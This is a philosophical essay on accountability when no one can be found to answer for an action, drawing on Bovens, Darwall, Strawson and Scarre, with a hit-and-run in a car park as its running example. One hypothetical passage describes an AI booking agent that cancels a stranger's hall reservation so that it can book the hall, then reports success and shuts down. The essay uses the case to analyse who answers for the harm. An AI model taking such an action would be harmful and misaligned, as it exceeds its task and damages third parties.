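# Can an action be accountable if no one can be called to answer for it? Identifying the actor and responsibility for AI agents

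## What does it mean for an action to have an address?

Accountability is a relation in which one party has to explain and justify what it did, and another may demand the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. This is difficult when there is nobody to question, as when the police never find the culprit or a committee produces a decision that none of its members made. AI agents add new cases. They are AI systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction at each step. An agent can damage a stranger's property and stop running before the stranger notices, and the person who started it may have left no name. Whether such an action can be accountable, even in principle, depends on what accountability requires and which requirement has not been met.

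Suppose a driver reversing out of a parking space scrapes the next car and leaves. The owner comes back to a long scratch and no note. Holding someone accountable could fail in three ways. First, there may be no one to blame, since as far as the owner can tell, the wind might have pushed a shopping trolley into the car. Second, if someone did do it, it may be that nobody knows who. Third, even if the owner learns the driver's name, it may be impossible to make the driver answer for the damage, because he or she may have moved abroad or died.

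Traffic law tries to make drivers identifiable by requiring them to give their names after an accident. In Great Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, *Duty of driver to stop, report accident and give information or documents*, requires a driver who damages another vehicle to stop and give a name and address to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. A driver who does not give them for any reason, such as the other car being empty, must report the accident to the police within twenty-four hours. California's rule, as set out in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 20002*, addresses the empty car more directly by requiring the driver to leave a written notice in a conspicuous place on the damaged vehicle, with a name, an address and a statement of the circumstances.

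### The actor and the forum

Most later writers start from a definition of accountability that comes from the study of European public institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain what it did and defend it to the forum, which may ask questions and reach a verdict that can have consequences for the actor. The forum can be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist, but it has to be a specific one. For Bovens, an agency that only publishes its files is transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to examine them.

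Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, surveyed a much wider literature, counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages of the term, and boiled them down to a common core. It has five elements, here with their counterparts in the car park:

1. someone who is to give an account (the driver);
2. an area of conduct that the account covers (driving near other people's property);
3. someone to whom the account is due (the owner, the police, perhaps a court);
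4. a right of that party to require information and justification;
5. a right to impose a sanction if the information or justification does not come.

Lindberg calls the party who receives the account the "principal", but that word means something else in discussions of AI agents, so "forum" is less likely to cause confusion.

The two definitions differ over sanctions. Bovens means consequences that follow the forum's judgement of the conduct, while Lindberg requires only that the forum be able to punish a refusal to account for it. British traffic law meets Lindberg's minimum, since a driver who neither stops nor reports commits an offence whatever he or she owes for the door. Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), who turn both definitions into causal models for engineers in *Designing Accountable Systems*, also read Bovens as requiring the actor to keep the forum regularly informed, and Lindberg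 as letting the forum ask whenever it likes. Bovens's own text is looser than that, but the distinction is useful here because a duty to come forward binds even a driver whom nobody can find, whereas a forum can't use its right to ask until there is someone to ask.

On paper, the scraped car case has every element. The driver had discretion over how to drive, and the law gives a forum the right to demand an account and to punish silence. Lindberg says that the first two elements together call for an "identifiable person or office", but this driver was identifiable, since a camera or a witness could have identified them. Nobody has, so the forum has no one to question. The driver therefore seems accountable, in the sense of owing an answer, but escapes being held to account, which would mean actually being called on to give it.

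A sceptic can reply that a demand nobody can direct at anyone has not yet created a relation, only the ingredients for one. Lindberg gives this some support by quoting John Stuart Mill: "Responsibility is null and void when nobody knows who is responsible." Mill was writing about government, however, and Lindberg uses the line to argue that public power needs an identifiable holder. *Mapping accountability* (Lindberg, 2013), a later version of the survey, adds that it makes no sense to call someone accountable who has no one to answer to. That describes a missing forum, whereas in the car park the forum, the car's owner, is present and the actor is missing. Neither definition explicitly covers that case. Bovens comes nearest, remarking that among ordinary citizens it is usually clear who has to render account and that the difficulty begins with large organisations, but the scraped car is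 an exception because it involves ordinary citizens and the driver is unknown.

### Who did it, who explains and who pays

Attributability, answerability and liability are closely related to accountability. An action is attributable to an actor when it properly counts as that actor's own. Answerability is being open to a request for one's reasons. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, ties it to standing, so that a person answers only to those entitled to ask. Liability is a legal duty to pay or suffer a penalty, and it can exist without moral fault.

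Responsibility can be divided if the driver was a courier in an employer's van. The scrape is attributable to the courier, who reversed without looking. The courier is also the one who can explain why, and is accountable for that explanation to the owner and, if necessary, to a court. But the employer may well have to pay, since many legal systems make employers pay for damage that their workers do on the job, even when the employer did nothing wrong. The owner could end up with full payment from a company that has nothing to explain, or a full and honest explanation from a courier who pays nothing.

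Philosophers also use "accountability" for one variety of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) treats the three as distinct conceptions and argues that T. M. Scanlon's rival theory merges the first two and neglects the third. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, links attributability to a person's character, answerability to their judgement, and accountability to their regard for others, so someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. Bovens uses "accountability" for a relation between an actor and a forum, not for a judgement of the quality of someone's will. The problem of missing actors arises for accountability in Bovens's sense.

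### Two senses of "address"

To address someone is to speak to them expecting that they can understand and reply. An address is also whatever lets a message arrive, such as a street number or an email account. An action's address, in this second sense, is whatever lets a demand to answer for the action reach someone who can answer. The person or body the demand is sent to is the addressee.

An address in the second sense need not be a name. A number plate works as one, although it names nobody and leads to the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving. For a range of driving offences, section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires the keeper to tell the police, on request, who the driver was. Keepers have a defence if they did not know and could not have found out with reasonable diligence. A company that relies on this defence must also show that it kept no record of its drivers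 and that this was reasonable. The law thus gives someone who may have done nothing a reason to direct the police to the driver.

Work on anonymity arrives at the same idea. Helen Nissenbaum, in *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age* (1999), in a passage that InterPARES Trust reproduces, argues that withholding a name no longer protects anyone, because other information can be enough to "get at, or get to, a person". GPPi's *rethinking anonymity for the information age* (2017) likewise describes anonymity as being unreachable, and adds that an organisation may be able to reach the holder of a pseudonym through other identifying data. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) objects to equating anonymity with unreachability. It grants that some criminals may not mind being known as long as they escape punishment, but argues that identification can do harm by itself. Bovens's account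 of consequences supports this objection, since it includes the collapse of a public reputation. A driver who has fled abroad can still lose a good name at home, but that does not give the owner an answer.

The claim that an action without an address cannot be accountable uses "address" in two senses that are easy to confuse: a means of reaching someone, and someone who can understand and reply. Neither is enough alone. Letters still arrive at the letterbox of a dissolved company, but no one is there to answer them. A driver who scrapes a car and leaves could understand a complaint and reply to it, but the car's owner has no way to reach them. The claim is most plausible when there is no one to speak to at all, for reasons found in theories of moral address. But people usually complain that a name or a record is missing, and it takes a further argument to show that there is no one to speak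 to, rather than just no means of reaching them.

### Untraced, unreachable, authorless

An action is unaddressed when no addressee is available for it, and this can come about in three ways.

An untraced action has a responsible actor whom nobody has identified. For example, a driver hits a parked car and leaves no note. Investigators can try to identify the driver from footage, paint samples or a witness.

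An actor can be identified and still be unreachable. The owner knows the driver's name, but the driver is dead, or lives where no court will act, or cannot change anything. A person can also become unreachable by losing the capacity to answer. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on answerability in morals and law, argues that a person's capacities matter both when they act and when they are held responsible. A driver who was fully capable at the time of the scrape may be unable to answer for it after a severe brain injury a week later.

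An action is authorless when no one meets the conditions for answering for it. Suppose a parked car rolls down a slope into its owner's door because a brake part has failed, and no driver, mechanic or manufacturer could have detected the flaw. An investigation would explain the damage completely but find no one to answer for it. Organisations can produce something similar. Bovens describes "orphaned decisions", made by people who leave before the results show, though Bovens also thinks a forum can often turn to the organisation itself.

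The owner looking at the scratch cannot tell whether the action is untraced, its actor is unreachable, or it has no author, because in all three cases there is no one to talk to. The difference matters for policy. Better tracing helps with untraced actions, does little about unreachable actors, and for authorless actions only confirms that there was nobody to find.

### When an AI agent acts

Suppose a customer asks an events company's AI agent to find and book a hall for a party on a certain Saturday. The company is the operator, which set the agent up and lets it run. The customer is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. An instance does the work. It is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and its own context, the material it is working from. This instance divides the job among three helper agents that it starts, each another instance of the same model.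 One searches for halls, one compares prices and one makes the booking. The booking helper finds that someone else has provisionally reserved the hall for that date, and that the hall's website lets any visitor cancel the reservation. It cancels the reservation, books the hall, reports success and shuts down. Some days later, the woman who made the original reservation discovers that she has nowhere to hold her wedding.

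The cancellation was an action, not a natural event. The customer made a request, the first instance told the booking helper to secure the date, and the helper issued the cancellation under permissions the company had chosen. How to distinguish the acting entities in such a chain is a separate problem. But if none of the people involved intended the cancellation or could have foreseen it, and if the helper is not the kind of thing that can answer for it, the action may have no author, even though a log records every step.

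Knowledge about the action is just as uneven. The hall's records may show the events company's account, so the stranger can find the operator within minutes, while nobody at the hall can tell which of four instances acted, or why. Or the company's own logs may show that the booking helper acted, and at what second, while the stranger has only a throwaway email address and can't trace the action or even tell that a company was involved.

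Getting an answer is even harder. The customer is easy to reach but has never heard of the cancellation. The company can explain the permissions it granted, though perhaps not why the helper took that route. The helper has stopped running, and a new instance of the same model could only guess without the helper's records. A company that keeps vans has to record who drove them or show that it was reasonable not to, and either way it knows there was a driver.

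*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the addresses hold. Robots and drones are working on earthquake relief under a human operator. Supplies arrive hours late, and the operator asks the delivery robot why. It replies that a rescue robot was blocking the direct route. The operator questions the rescue robot, then returns to the delivery robot and learns that it also met an uncharted obstacle and that a rule had kept it from requesting a new aerial survey. The operator changes the rule. Later a supervisor also calls the operator to account, for postponing drone maintenance without consulting a technician. The operator can get answers from the machines because each has a stable label, is still there when the operator asks, and has kept the information it needs to reply. The paper notes that an agent may have to decide during a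 task what information to store in case someone asks. The booking helper did none of this, and its task did not require it.

The company may still owe the stranger an account. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports Nissenbaum's view that a person can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a technological artifact has caused without being responsible for it. For Lechterman, accountability requires that the parties agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and that those who owe accounts can give them. Both conditions presuppose that the parties have found each other.

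Even when the person who acted is known, present and willing to answer, her account may be worth little. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public employee who ranks job applicants with rating software. She has been poorly trained and does not know that the software is unsuited to the post she is filling. Asked for her reasons, she truthfully says that the tool seemed the fairest and most accurate method she had time for. Loi and Spielkamp hold that no reasonable questioner should be satisfied with this, and that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability either. Her managers, who pressed her to use the software, owe the rejected applicant no explanation.

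## Why would accountability need someone to address?

Bovens and Lindberg define accountability, but their definitions do not explain what would be wrong with holding a baby or a thunderstorm to account. Philosophers who write about blame do try to explain this. Several of them think that a demand makes sense only if the person at the receiving end could respond to it. Put together with the definitions, their work yields an argument that an action with no addressee cannot be accountable. No single author seems to have published the argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction:

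1. To be accountable for an action is to be open to a legitimate demand to answer for it.
2. A demand to answer needs an addressee who is able to take it up.
3. An unaddressed action offers no such addressee.
4. So no one is accountable for an unaddressed action.

People and organisations answer for actions, so calling an action "accountable" means only that someone owes an answer for it. Premise 1 comes mainly from Stephen Darwall, who explains moral obligation in terms of what people may demand of one another. Premise 2 comes from Gary Watson and later writers who treat blame as a form of address. Premise 3 seems to be a matter of definition, though it has more than one meaning.

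The published argument closest to this reconstruction is what Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, calls the argument from communication. Blame involves a blamer and a "blamee", and morally responsible agents are those eligible to be the blamee. Blame is a message directed at the blamee. Nobody can be the addressee of a message without the capacity to respond to it, just as nobody can be a groom without the capacity to make a promise. So responsible agents must have that capacity. Macnamara asks which agents are responsible, with psychopaths as the disputed case. The reconstruction is about actions instead, and an action can lack an addressee for reasons unrelated to anyone's capacities.

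### Resentment as a demand

Much of this literature starts from Strawson's (1962) lecture on free will, *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson points out that if someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes". They respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in their actions, and they rest on a demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of regard. Nobody has to say this demand aloud. Strawson writes that "the making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes", so the owner of the scraped car has already made it, even alone in the car park.

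Strawson sorts the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" remove resentment about the particular injury, but we still expect regard from the person. "He's only a child" and "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" lead us to suspend the reactive attitudes and adopt an objective attitude, seeing the person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson thinks we may talk and even negotiate with such a person, but we cannot reason with them. "Nobody knows who he was" belongs in neither group, because not knowing the driver's name gives the owner no reason to think that the driver meant well or is beyond reasoning with.

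Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) added the idea of address. Watson calls the reactive attitudes "incipient forms of communication", in a passage quoted in Wang's *The Communication Argument and the Pluralist Challenge*, and uses this to explain why we exempt children. Resentment addresses a complaint and a demand to someone, so it loses its point as moral address when a child cannot understand them. Uselessness cannot be the explanation, because showing resentment to a small child often has good effects. Premise 2 develops from this idea of address.

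McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility*, extends the idea to a whole exchange. An action has a meaning that depends on the quality of the agent's will, much as an utterance expresses what the speaker means. Those who blame the agent are replying to that meaning, and the agent can then reply with an apology, an excuse or a justification. If a driver scrapes a car and leaves without a note, the action suggests that the owner's loss did not matter to the driver. The owner's anger is a reply, but the driver is not there to answer it.

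Botting, in *A dialectical model of moral address*, raises the obvious difficulty that if communication is what warrants blame, blaming someone who is absent seems unwarranted. As Botting reports it, McKenna answers that blame delivered in person is the model case, and that the theory holds of other cases to the extent that they resemble it. McKenna is not trying to give necessary and sufficient conditions. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory less useful for showing that the untraced driver is not accountable. On McKenna's view, the missing reply makes this an untypical case of blame and does not settle whether the driver is responsible. Botting instead treats blame as a commitment that the speaker takes on, which can be warranted whether or not the speaker feels resentment.

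### Authority and the implicit RSVP

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, introduces second-personal reasons with the case of someone standing on your foot. You could let him see that you are in pain, with words or just a whimper. If he has any sympathy, he will want the pain to stop and notice that he is well placed to stop it. Or you could demand that he get off. In demanding this, you would give him a second-personal reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand and his accountability for meeting it.

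Darwall defines authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and responsibility to someone in terms of one another. He holds that a conclusion about any of them can follow only from premises that include at least one of them. He also holds a strong form of premise 1, that nobody can be morally obligated without being responsible to someone for complying. He imagines a man who scrupulously keeps off other people's feet because he accepts a rule against treading on them, but who denies that anyone, even God, may demand this of him. In Darwall's view, this man cannot consistently think he is morally obligated to keep off their feet.

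Darwall (2017), in *What Are Moral Reasons?*, connects obligation to blame by holding that an act is wrong if and only if it is of a kind that would be blameworthy to perform without an adequate excuse. To blame people is implicitly to demand that they take responsibility for what they did, for example by feeling guilt. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, quotes Darwall as saying that blame and resentment come with "an implicit RSVP".

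Holding someone accountable involves making a demand of them, which presupposes that they can respond to it. Darwall distinguishes this from goading people with threats or rewards, which works on anyone who cares about the consequences. Someone who makes a demand wants the other person to comply because they recognise it as legitimate. In Schaab's version of Darwall's example, when Bella tells Arnold to get off her foot, she presupposes that he could demand the same of himself. Without this capacity, which Darwall calls second-personal competence, a creature cannot be accountable for standing on someone's foot, even if fear can make it move.

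However, nobody has to have made the demand yet. Schaab rejects a reading of Darwall on which Bella's words alone put Arnold under an obligation. Arnold ought to get off her foot before she says anything. Similarly, the driver owes the owner an account even while the owner is still in the shop, unaware that anything has happened. Darwall requires one party to have the authority to make the demand and the other to be competent to respond to it. Whether anyone can deliver the demand is a separate question.

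### Can there be an action that no one did?

The theory of action offers a shorter argument for a similar conclusion. If every action needs an agent, then perhaps a supposed action with nobody behind it is not an action, and there is nothing to be accountable for.

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant builds responsibility into the definition of a person. A person is a subject whose actions can be imputed to them, while a thing is something to which nothing can be imputed. To impute an action is to judge that someone is its author, meaning its free cause, and Kant calls an action seen this way a deed. The bad results of a wrongful action can also be imputed to its author. The courier who reversed without looking is therefore the author of the scratch, even though he didn't mean to make it.

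Davidson's *Agency* (1971) gives a less demanding test, on which an event is an action if some agent did it intentionally under some description. If I deliberately empty a cup of coffee that I believe is tea, I don't spill the coffee intentionally, but spilling it is still my action because I emptied the cup intentionally. If you jog my elbow and the coffee spills, the spilling is not my action. An action can also be described by its effects. The courier intended only to reverse, but reversing caused the scratch, so "scratching the car" also describes what he did.

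On Davidson's account, an action with no agent is a contradiction. When the wind pushes a trolley into a car door, the damage is merely an event. But an action can still lack an author, because it can have an agent and leave nobody who must answer for it. In the case of the parked car that rolled down the slope when an undetectable flaw made its brake fail, someone parked it there on purpose, and the damage was an effect of the parking. That person is therefore an agent by Davidson's test, though nobody would think someone so careful has anything to answer for. It is harder to call them the author of the damage by Kant's test, because they did nothing wrong.

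Something similar is true of the cancelled wedding reservation. Someone at the events company deliberately gave the booking helper its permissions, and the loss of the hall was one of the effects. So there was a human action in the chain whether or not the helper can intend anything. But Davidson's criterion was not meant to settle whether anyone at the company must answer for the cancellation. The argument from action theory rules out actions that nobody did, but it needs something like premise 2 to support any conclusion about accountability.

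### Answering to oneself

Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, agrees with Darwall that second-personal reasons explain what it means to owe something to someone. We may have a duty to look after a painting, for example, without owing it to the painting. But Korsgaard disagrees about where the authority behind a demand comes from. A self-conscious creature that is tempted to do something can ask whether it should. In answering, it lays down a law for itself and is accountable to itself if it breaks it. Every rational agent therefore has "a second-personal voice within", before anyone else has demanded anything.

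Darwall answers by describing a naive practical reasoner, who treats his desires as a kind of perception of what is valuable and acts on what he seems to see. He deliberates, apparently without giving himself laws. If such a reasoner is possible, deliberating does not by itself reveal any authority over oneself, and we discover that authority only by making demands and responding to them. Korsgaard doubts that reasons of this kind are coherent, because they would have authority over the mind without getting it from the mind, and a will that simply accepted them would be directed by something alien to it.

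The two positions are closer than they sound. Korsgaard concedes that the inner voice is not enough, since it shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way, not that I owe it to you. Schaab notes that Darwall regards the second-person standpoint as a version of the first-person one, and objects only to theories of the first-person standpoint that leave out relations of accountability. Korsgaard and Darwall also both think that anyone others can hold to account must be able to hold themselves to account.

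The dispute matters to the reconstructed argument mainly in the case of the untraced driver. If Korsgaard is right, the driver can be accountable to himself for the rest of his life, even if no one else can find him. But his private remorse doesn't give the owner an explanation. Accountability to oneself also doesn't help with authorless actions, because there is no one who could ask themselves the relevant question.

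### Blame that nobody hears

Other critics doubt that blame is a form of address. T. M. Scanlon, whose theory rests on attributability, holds that to blame people is to revise one's attitudes towards them in response to the attitudes their behaviour expressed. Macnamara quotes him as saying that this is "not, even incipiently, a form of communication". Telling people that you blame them may be pointless if they cannot appreciate it, but the blame can still be appropriate. On Scanlon's view, a car owner who thinks worse of the unknown driver has already blamed that driver.

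Macnamara replies that "communication" can mean either the sending of a message or the message itself. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is still in the garage, because it has a content and a function, which is to get people to respect that content. Resentment also has a content, that someone has done wrong. Its function is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge this, typically by feeling guilt and making amends. Macnamara uses "function" as biologists do when they say hearts are for pumping. People still feel resentment partly because it has often produced guilt, which repairs relationships.

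This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Macnamara cites research in which frightened faces produced fear in others and distressed faces produced sympathy, but concedes that there is no specific evidence about resentful faces. The reply also implies that a message can have an addressee it has no prospect of reaching, because it counts unexpressed resentment as a message to the wrongdoer.

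In a different objection, Matthew Talbert asks why it should matter whether the target of blame is capable of responding, if blame can be fitting when it gets no response. Prisoners in Nazi concentration camps surely blamed their murderers, and their condemnation still had a point even though it failed to move them. Watson answers that refusing to respond is categorically different from being unable to. A Nazi or a Mafioso occasionally returns to the moral point of view through sensibilities he had suppressed, but Watson supposes that a psychopath has no such point of view to return to.

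Macnamara thinks this is right but doesn't explain why the difference matters, and borrows an explanation from J. L. Austin's work on how speech acts go wrong. Promising a donkey a carrot misfires, however sincere the promise, because donkeys are not the kind of thing one can make promises to. Blaming someone who cannot respond misfires in the same way, but blaming the guard does not, even though he will ignore it. This explanation depends on a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, and Macnamara admits to offering only preliminary remarks on that.

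Blame may also have more than one audience. Angela Smith argues that blame is a protest that sometimes seeks acknowledgement only from the wider moral community. Macnamara accepts the wider audience but insists that blame always addresses the wrongdoer too, like an open letter that has a named recipient but that everyone may read. Wang is less sure that the communication argument works if blame has several aims, and distinguishes three meanings of "aim". An aim can be what the blamer intends, the function of blame as a practice, or a metaphor for a norm about whom it is appropriate to blame. The car's owner may intend only to vent anger or warn other drivers, but resentment could still have the function of drawing an admission from the culprit. Premise 2, however, needs the norm that it is appropriate to demand an answer only from someone able to give one. Deriving that norm from one function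 of blame takes further argument when blame has other functions too. Wang suggests that the most promising repair is to tie blame's functions, and the capacities they require, to particular contexts.

These objections weaken the claim that all blame is address more than they weaken premise 2. Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) separates attributability from accountability, and only accountability involves demands that others may make. If Scanlon is right about blame, people can judge an actor without being able to ask that actor anything. That judgment would be about attributability, whereas premise 2 is about answers.

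### From blaming to being responsible

Even a perfect theory of blame might not reveal who is responsible. On one reading of Strawson, people are responsible if and only if it is correct to hold them responsible, and the practice of blaming settles when that is correct. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, reverses this explanation and suggests that it is correct to hold people responsible when they are responsible. On his view, people who cause harm are responsible if they had decisive reason not to and failed to exercise their capacity to control themselves. Smith explains this capacity by comparing what happened with what could easily have happened. For example, a driver who did not check his mirror had the capacity but failed to use it if small changes in where he directed his attention would have led him to check.

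All these facts are fixed by the time the bumper touches the door. They don't change if the owner can't identify the driver, or even if the driver later loses the ability to understand a complaint.

A defender of the address theory can accept Smith's view that responsibility explains why blame is correct. Macnamara starts only from the claim that responsible agents are eligible for blame, which could be true even if Smith is right, and every responsible agent might still have the capacity to respond. But the defender cannot conclude that someone is not responsible just because blaming them would go wrong. Macnamara explicitly warns against that inference, because blame can go wrong for many reasons, including terrible consequences, that have no bearing on whether the target is a responsible agent. Not knowing where to send a complaint looks like another such reason.

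### What "offers no addressee" can mean

The reconstructed argument is valid if "addressee" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. Watson, Darwall and Macnamara support premise 2 only if an addressee is someone who can take up the demand. So premise 3 must mean that no one who can do this stands in the right relation to the action. Whether that is true depends on why the action is unaddressed and, if the actor is unreachable, on whether they could still answer.

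| Why the action is unaddressed | What "offers no addressee" means | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| It is authorless | Nobody meets the conditions for answering | Yes |
| It is untraced | Somebody does, but nobody knows who | No |
| Its actor is known but out of reach | Somebody does, but will not or need not respond | No |
| Its actor has lost the capacity to answer | Somebody once did | Only if the capacity has to last |

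The argument works for authorless actions, but its conclusion is nearly true by definition. The address theories add an explanation of why being able to respond is one of the conditions for answering. They do not help determine whether a given action is authorless, and failing to find an author is weak evidence that there is none.

With an untraced action, the argument equivocates. Premise 2 concerns a person who could understand and reply, while premise 3 is true only in the sense that nobody can get a message to that person. To make the argument valid again, one would have to change premise 2 so that a demand needs a means of delivery. None of the address theories supports that change, and Macnamara's sign in the garage counts against it. (Whether it makes sense to blame someone unknown is a harder matter, as is blaming the dead.)

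A driver who has fled abroad is like Talbert's executioners in that he can take up the demand and chooses not to, so he remains its addressee. The driver who suffers a severe brain injury a week after the scrape is a harder case. On Smith's account, he is still responsible for the scrape because he had the necessary capacities when he reversed. On Macnamara's, he is no longer eligible for blame, although it would still be accurate to represent him as having done wrong. If accountability is owing an answer, it is odd to say either that he owes one he can never give or that his injury cancelled what he owed the owner.

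A different argument does fit untraced actions. If premise 1 is about being held to account, premise 2 can require that the demand for an answer reach the actor, so nobody is held to account for an action while it remains untraced. That is a good reason to install cameras in car parks, but it doesn't settle whether an untraced driver owes an answer. The idea that an unaddressed action cannot be accountable *in principle* is plausible because of authorless actions, though most of the examples given for it are untraced ones.

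"Answer" can also have more than one meaning. For Macnamara, answering blame means feeling guilt and making amends, which only the wrongdoer can do. If I tell my children to clean their rooms and their grandmother does it, they still haven't done what I asked. A forum, however, wants an explanation, and an organisation can often give one when the individual has gone. So even if nobody deserved blame for cancelling the wedding reservation, the woman who lost her hall could still be entitled to hear from the events company why its agent was able to cancel it.

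## Can an unknown person be accountable?

The owner of the scraped car knows almost nothing about the driver except that the driver scraped the car, but that may be enough to direct a demand at someone. "Whoever scraped my car" works as a definite description, a phrase that refers to something by stating a condition only that thing meets. If one person scraped the car, the phrase refers to that person, even if nobody ever learns who it was.

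Scarre (2016), in *Forgiveness and Identification*, asks whether a victim can forgive an offender whom she knows only in this way. Forgiving someone differs from demanding an answer, but both need a target, so forgiveness is a good test of how much a victim has to know. If a man in a red hat throws a stone at you during a street protest, you can point to him without knowing his name. Gordon Wilson, whose daughter died when the IRA bombed Enniskillen in 1987, could not point to anyone, yet he forgave the bomber. Scarre observes that Wilson knew enough about Northern Ireland's politics to guess at the bomber's motives. A victim who knows only that somebody did it can still refer to the offender, but has very little basis for forgiveness.

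The car's owner is close to that minimum, and cannot tell whether the driver was callous or didn't notice the bump. There may not even have been a driver. If the wind pushed a trolley into the door, "whoever scraped my car" refers to no one, though the owner may be just as angry. A demand can be addressed to an untraced person, but the owner may not know whether there is anyone to address.

### Craig, Jerry and the broken window

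In Scarre's main example, some boys are playing football in your street. One of them accidentally kicks the ball through your study window, and they run away. You are furious at first, but then reflect that they have nowhere else to play and are usually polite, and you forgive the boy who did it, whoever he was. A short-sighted neighbour tells you it was Craig Potter, but it was actually Jerry Lindley. You now believe you have forgiven Craig, but Scarre holds that you have forgiven Jerry, because you forgave the boy who broke the window.

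In a second version, you are the short-sighted one. You see Jerry standing there appalled, mistake him for Craig, and eventually forgive Craig. This time you have forgiven Craig himself for something he didn't do, because you didn't pick him out by a description that fits Jerry. This verdict is open to dispute, since you saw a particular boy and may have meant *that* boy, in which case you forgave Jerry and only got his name wrong. The verdict is more convincing if you had Craig in mind, with his own character and history, when you forgave.

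Even then, Scarre thinks you may have forgiven Jerry by proxy. Jerry must have done it, and you must be ready to forgive him at once if you learn the truth, because it makes no difference to you which boy it was. If you think Jerry is a troublemaker and would have been slower to forgive him, you have not forgiven him by proxy, even if your low opinion of him is just prejudice.

A demand for an answer is harder to transfer. Suppose Craig takes the blame to shield his friend Jerry. He can tell Jerry that you were forgiving about it, and Jerry may reasonably feel that the matter is closed. But Craig can't tell you what Jerry was thinking when he kicked the ball, and if you make Craig pay for the glass, you wrong him. Having a name therefore carries a risk, because a demand addressed to Craig will reach him whether or not he broke the window. A demand addressed to whoever broke it is never aimed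 at the wrong boy, though it may not reach anyone.

Scarre suggests a limit on forgiving unidentified offenders for some serious wrongs against the person. It is hard to imagine a woman forgiving a rapist without knowing precisely who he is, however many descriptions of him she has. It is also harder to believe that she could forgive him by proxy. The offender's identity matters less in more impersonal crimes, such as car theft or internet fraud. Scarre points to the intimate nature of rape to explain the difference. Seriousness alone can't explain it, since Wilson forgave an unknown man for killing his daughter. This limit concerns what a victim can bring herself to do, and gives no reason to think that an unidentified rapist owes her any less.

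### Located but never named

In Frederick Forsyth's novel *The Day of the Jackal*, the French police know a professional assassin only by a code name. He fires at President de Gaulle, and the police kill him before he can fire again. Neither the police nor the people who hired him ever learn his real name. Barcz, Gryz and Wierzbicki (2018), in *The Logical Structure of Intentional Anonymity*, argue that the police still identified him.

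They treat anonymity as a relation. A person is anonymous to someone else under a description P, such as "the sender of the bombs", if he or she takes steps to stop them from connecting P with some other description, R. Theodore Kaczynski, the American who posted bombs to universities and airlines between 1978 and 1995, is one of their examples. People in Kaczynski's home town of Lincoln, Montana, knew that someone was sending the bombs and also knew Kaczynski. In logical notation, they knew that

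∃x P(x) and ∃x R(x),

where R is "is the man called Kaczynski". They did not know that

∃x (P(x) ∧ R(x)),

which says that one and the same person fits both descriptions. For Barcz and colleagues, an investigator has identified someone on acquiring information from which, given background knowledge, the second formula follows.

Which R matters depends on why the person is hiding. The Jackal needed to conceal where he was. When a policeman heard a sound from the Jackal's room, he could connect "the man who is trying to kill the president" with "the man in that room", and this was enough to stop the assassin. The police had the wrong name for him, Charles Calthrop, which belonged to a man who had nothing to do with the plot. This made no difference, because they found him by his location.

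Conversely, a description can fit exactly one person without helping anyone find them. A fingerprint at a crime scene belongs to one person, but the police can't use it to reach that person if they have never taken the person's prints and have no suspect. Nissenbaum, whose work on anonymity Barcz and colleagues build on, calls such marks opaque identifiers. Even a name can be an opaque identifier. Learning that Walter Scott wrote *Rob Roy* won't help you find its author if you know nothing else about Walter Scott and can't find out more.

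Someone can therefore be reached to answer for an action without being named, and knowing a person's name is not always enough to reach them. Scarre describes a repentant offender who is too embarrassed to reveal himself but sends apologies and makes reparations through a third party. The victim could presumably send questions back the same way. Sealed identities for AI agents also depend on separating reachability from naming, since they let someone trace an agent to a person without making that person's name public.

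However, the police stopped the Jackal without asking him anything, so his case is not a model of accountability. Barcz and colleagues also consider a bomber hiding in a building that the police have surrounded. The police can prevent the attack, but they cannot punish the bomber because they don't know which of the people inside he is. He is therefore still anonymous for the purpose of punishment, though not for prevention. To get an explanation, a forum needs to find the right person alive and able to talk.

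A speaker who deliberately conceals her identity is also answerable for doing so and for the effects of hiding. A whistleblower who fears retaliation may have a good justification, while someone who sends an anonymous threat does not. *Sincerely, Anonymous* (Paterson, 2020) distinguishes "anonymized" speech, where someone deliberately keeps the audience from identifying the speaker, from speech that is anonymous by accident. For example, two people who shout their names at each other in a dark, noisy club may both remain unknown without trying to hide.

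Paterson is writing about speech, but the point also applies in the car park. A driver who slips away has to answer for the scratch and for making it hard to find out who caused it. Similarly, traffic law makes it a separate offence to fail to leave one's details or report the accident. If hiding gives the driver more to answer for, it can hardly remove their accountability.

### Blame that cannot arrive

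The owner may be angry with the driver for weeks and never say so. Watson and Darwall think blame is a form of address, but people often blame those who will never hear it. Portmore, in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, notes that people can keep blame private and that they blame the dead as well as the living. Both are awkward for address theories, because private blame is never communicated and the dead cannot receive it.

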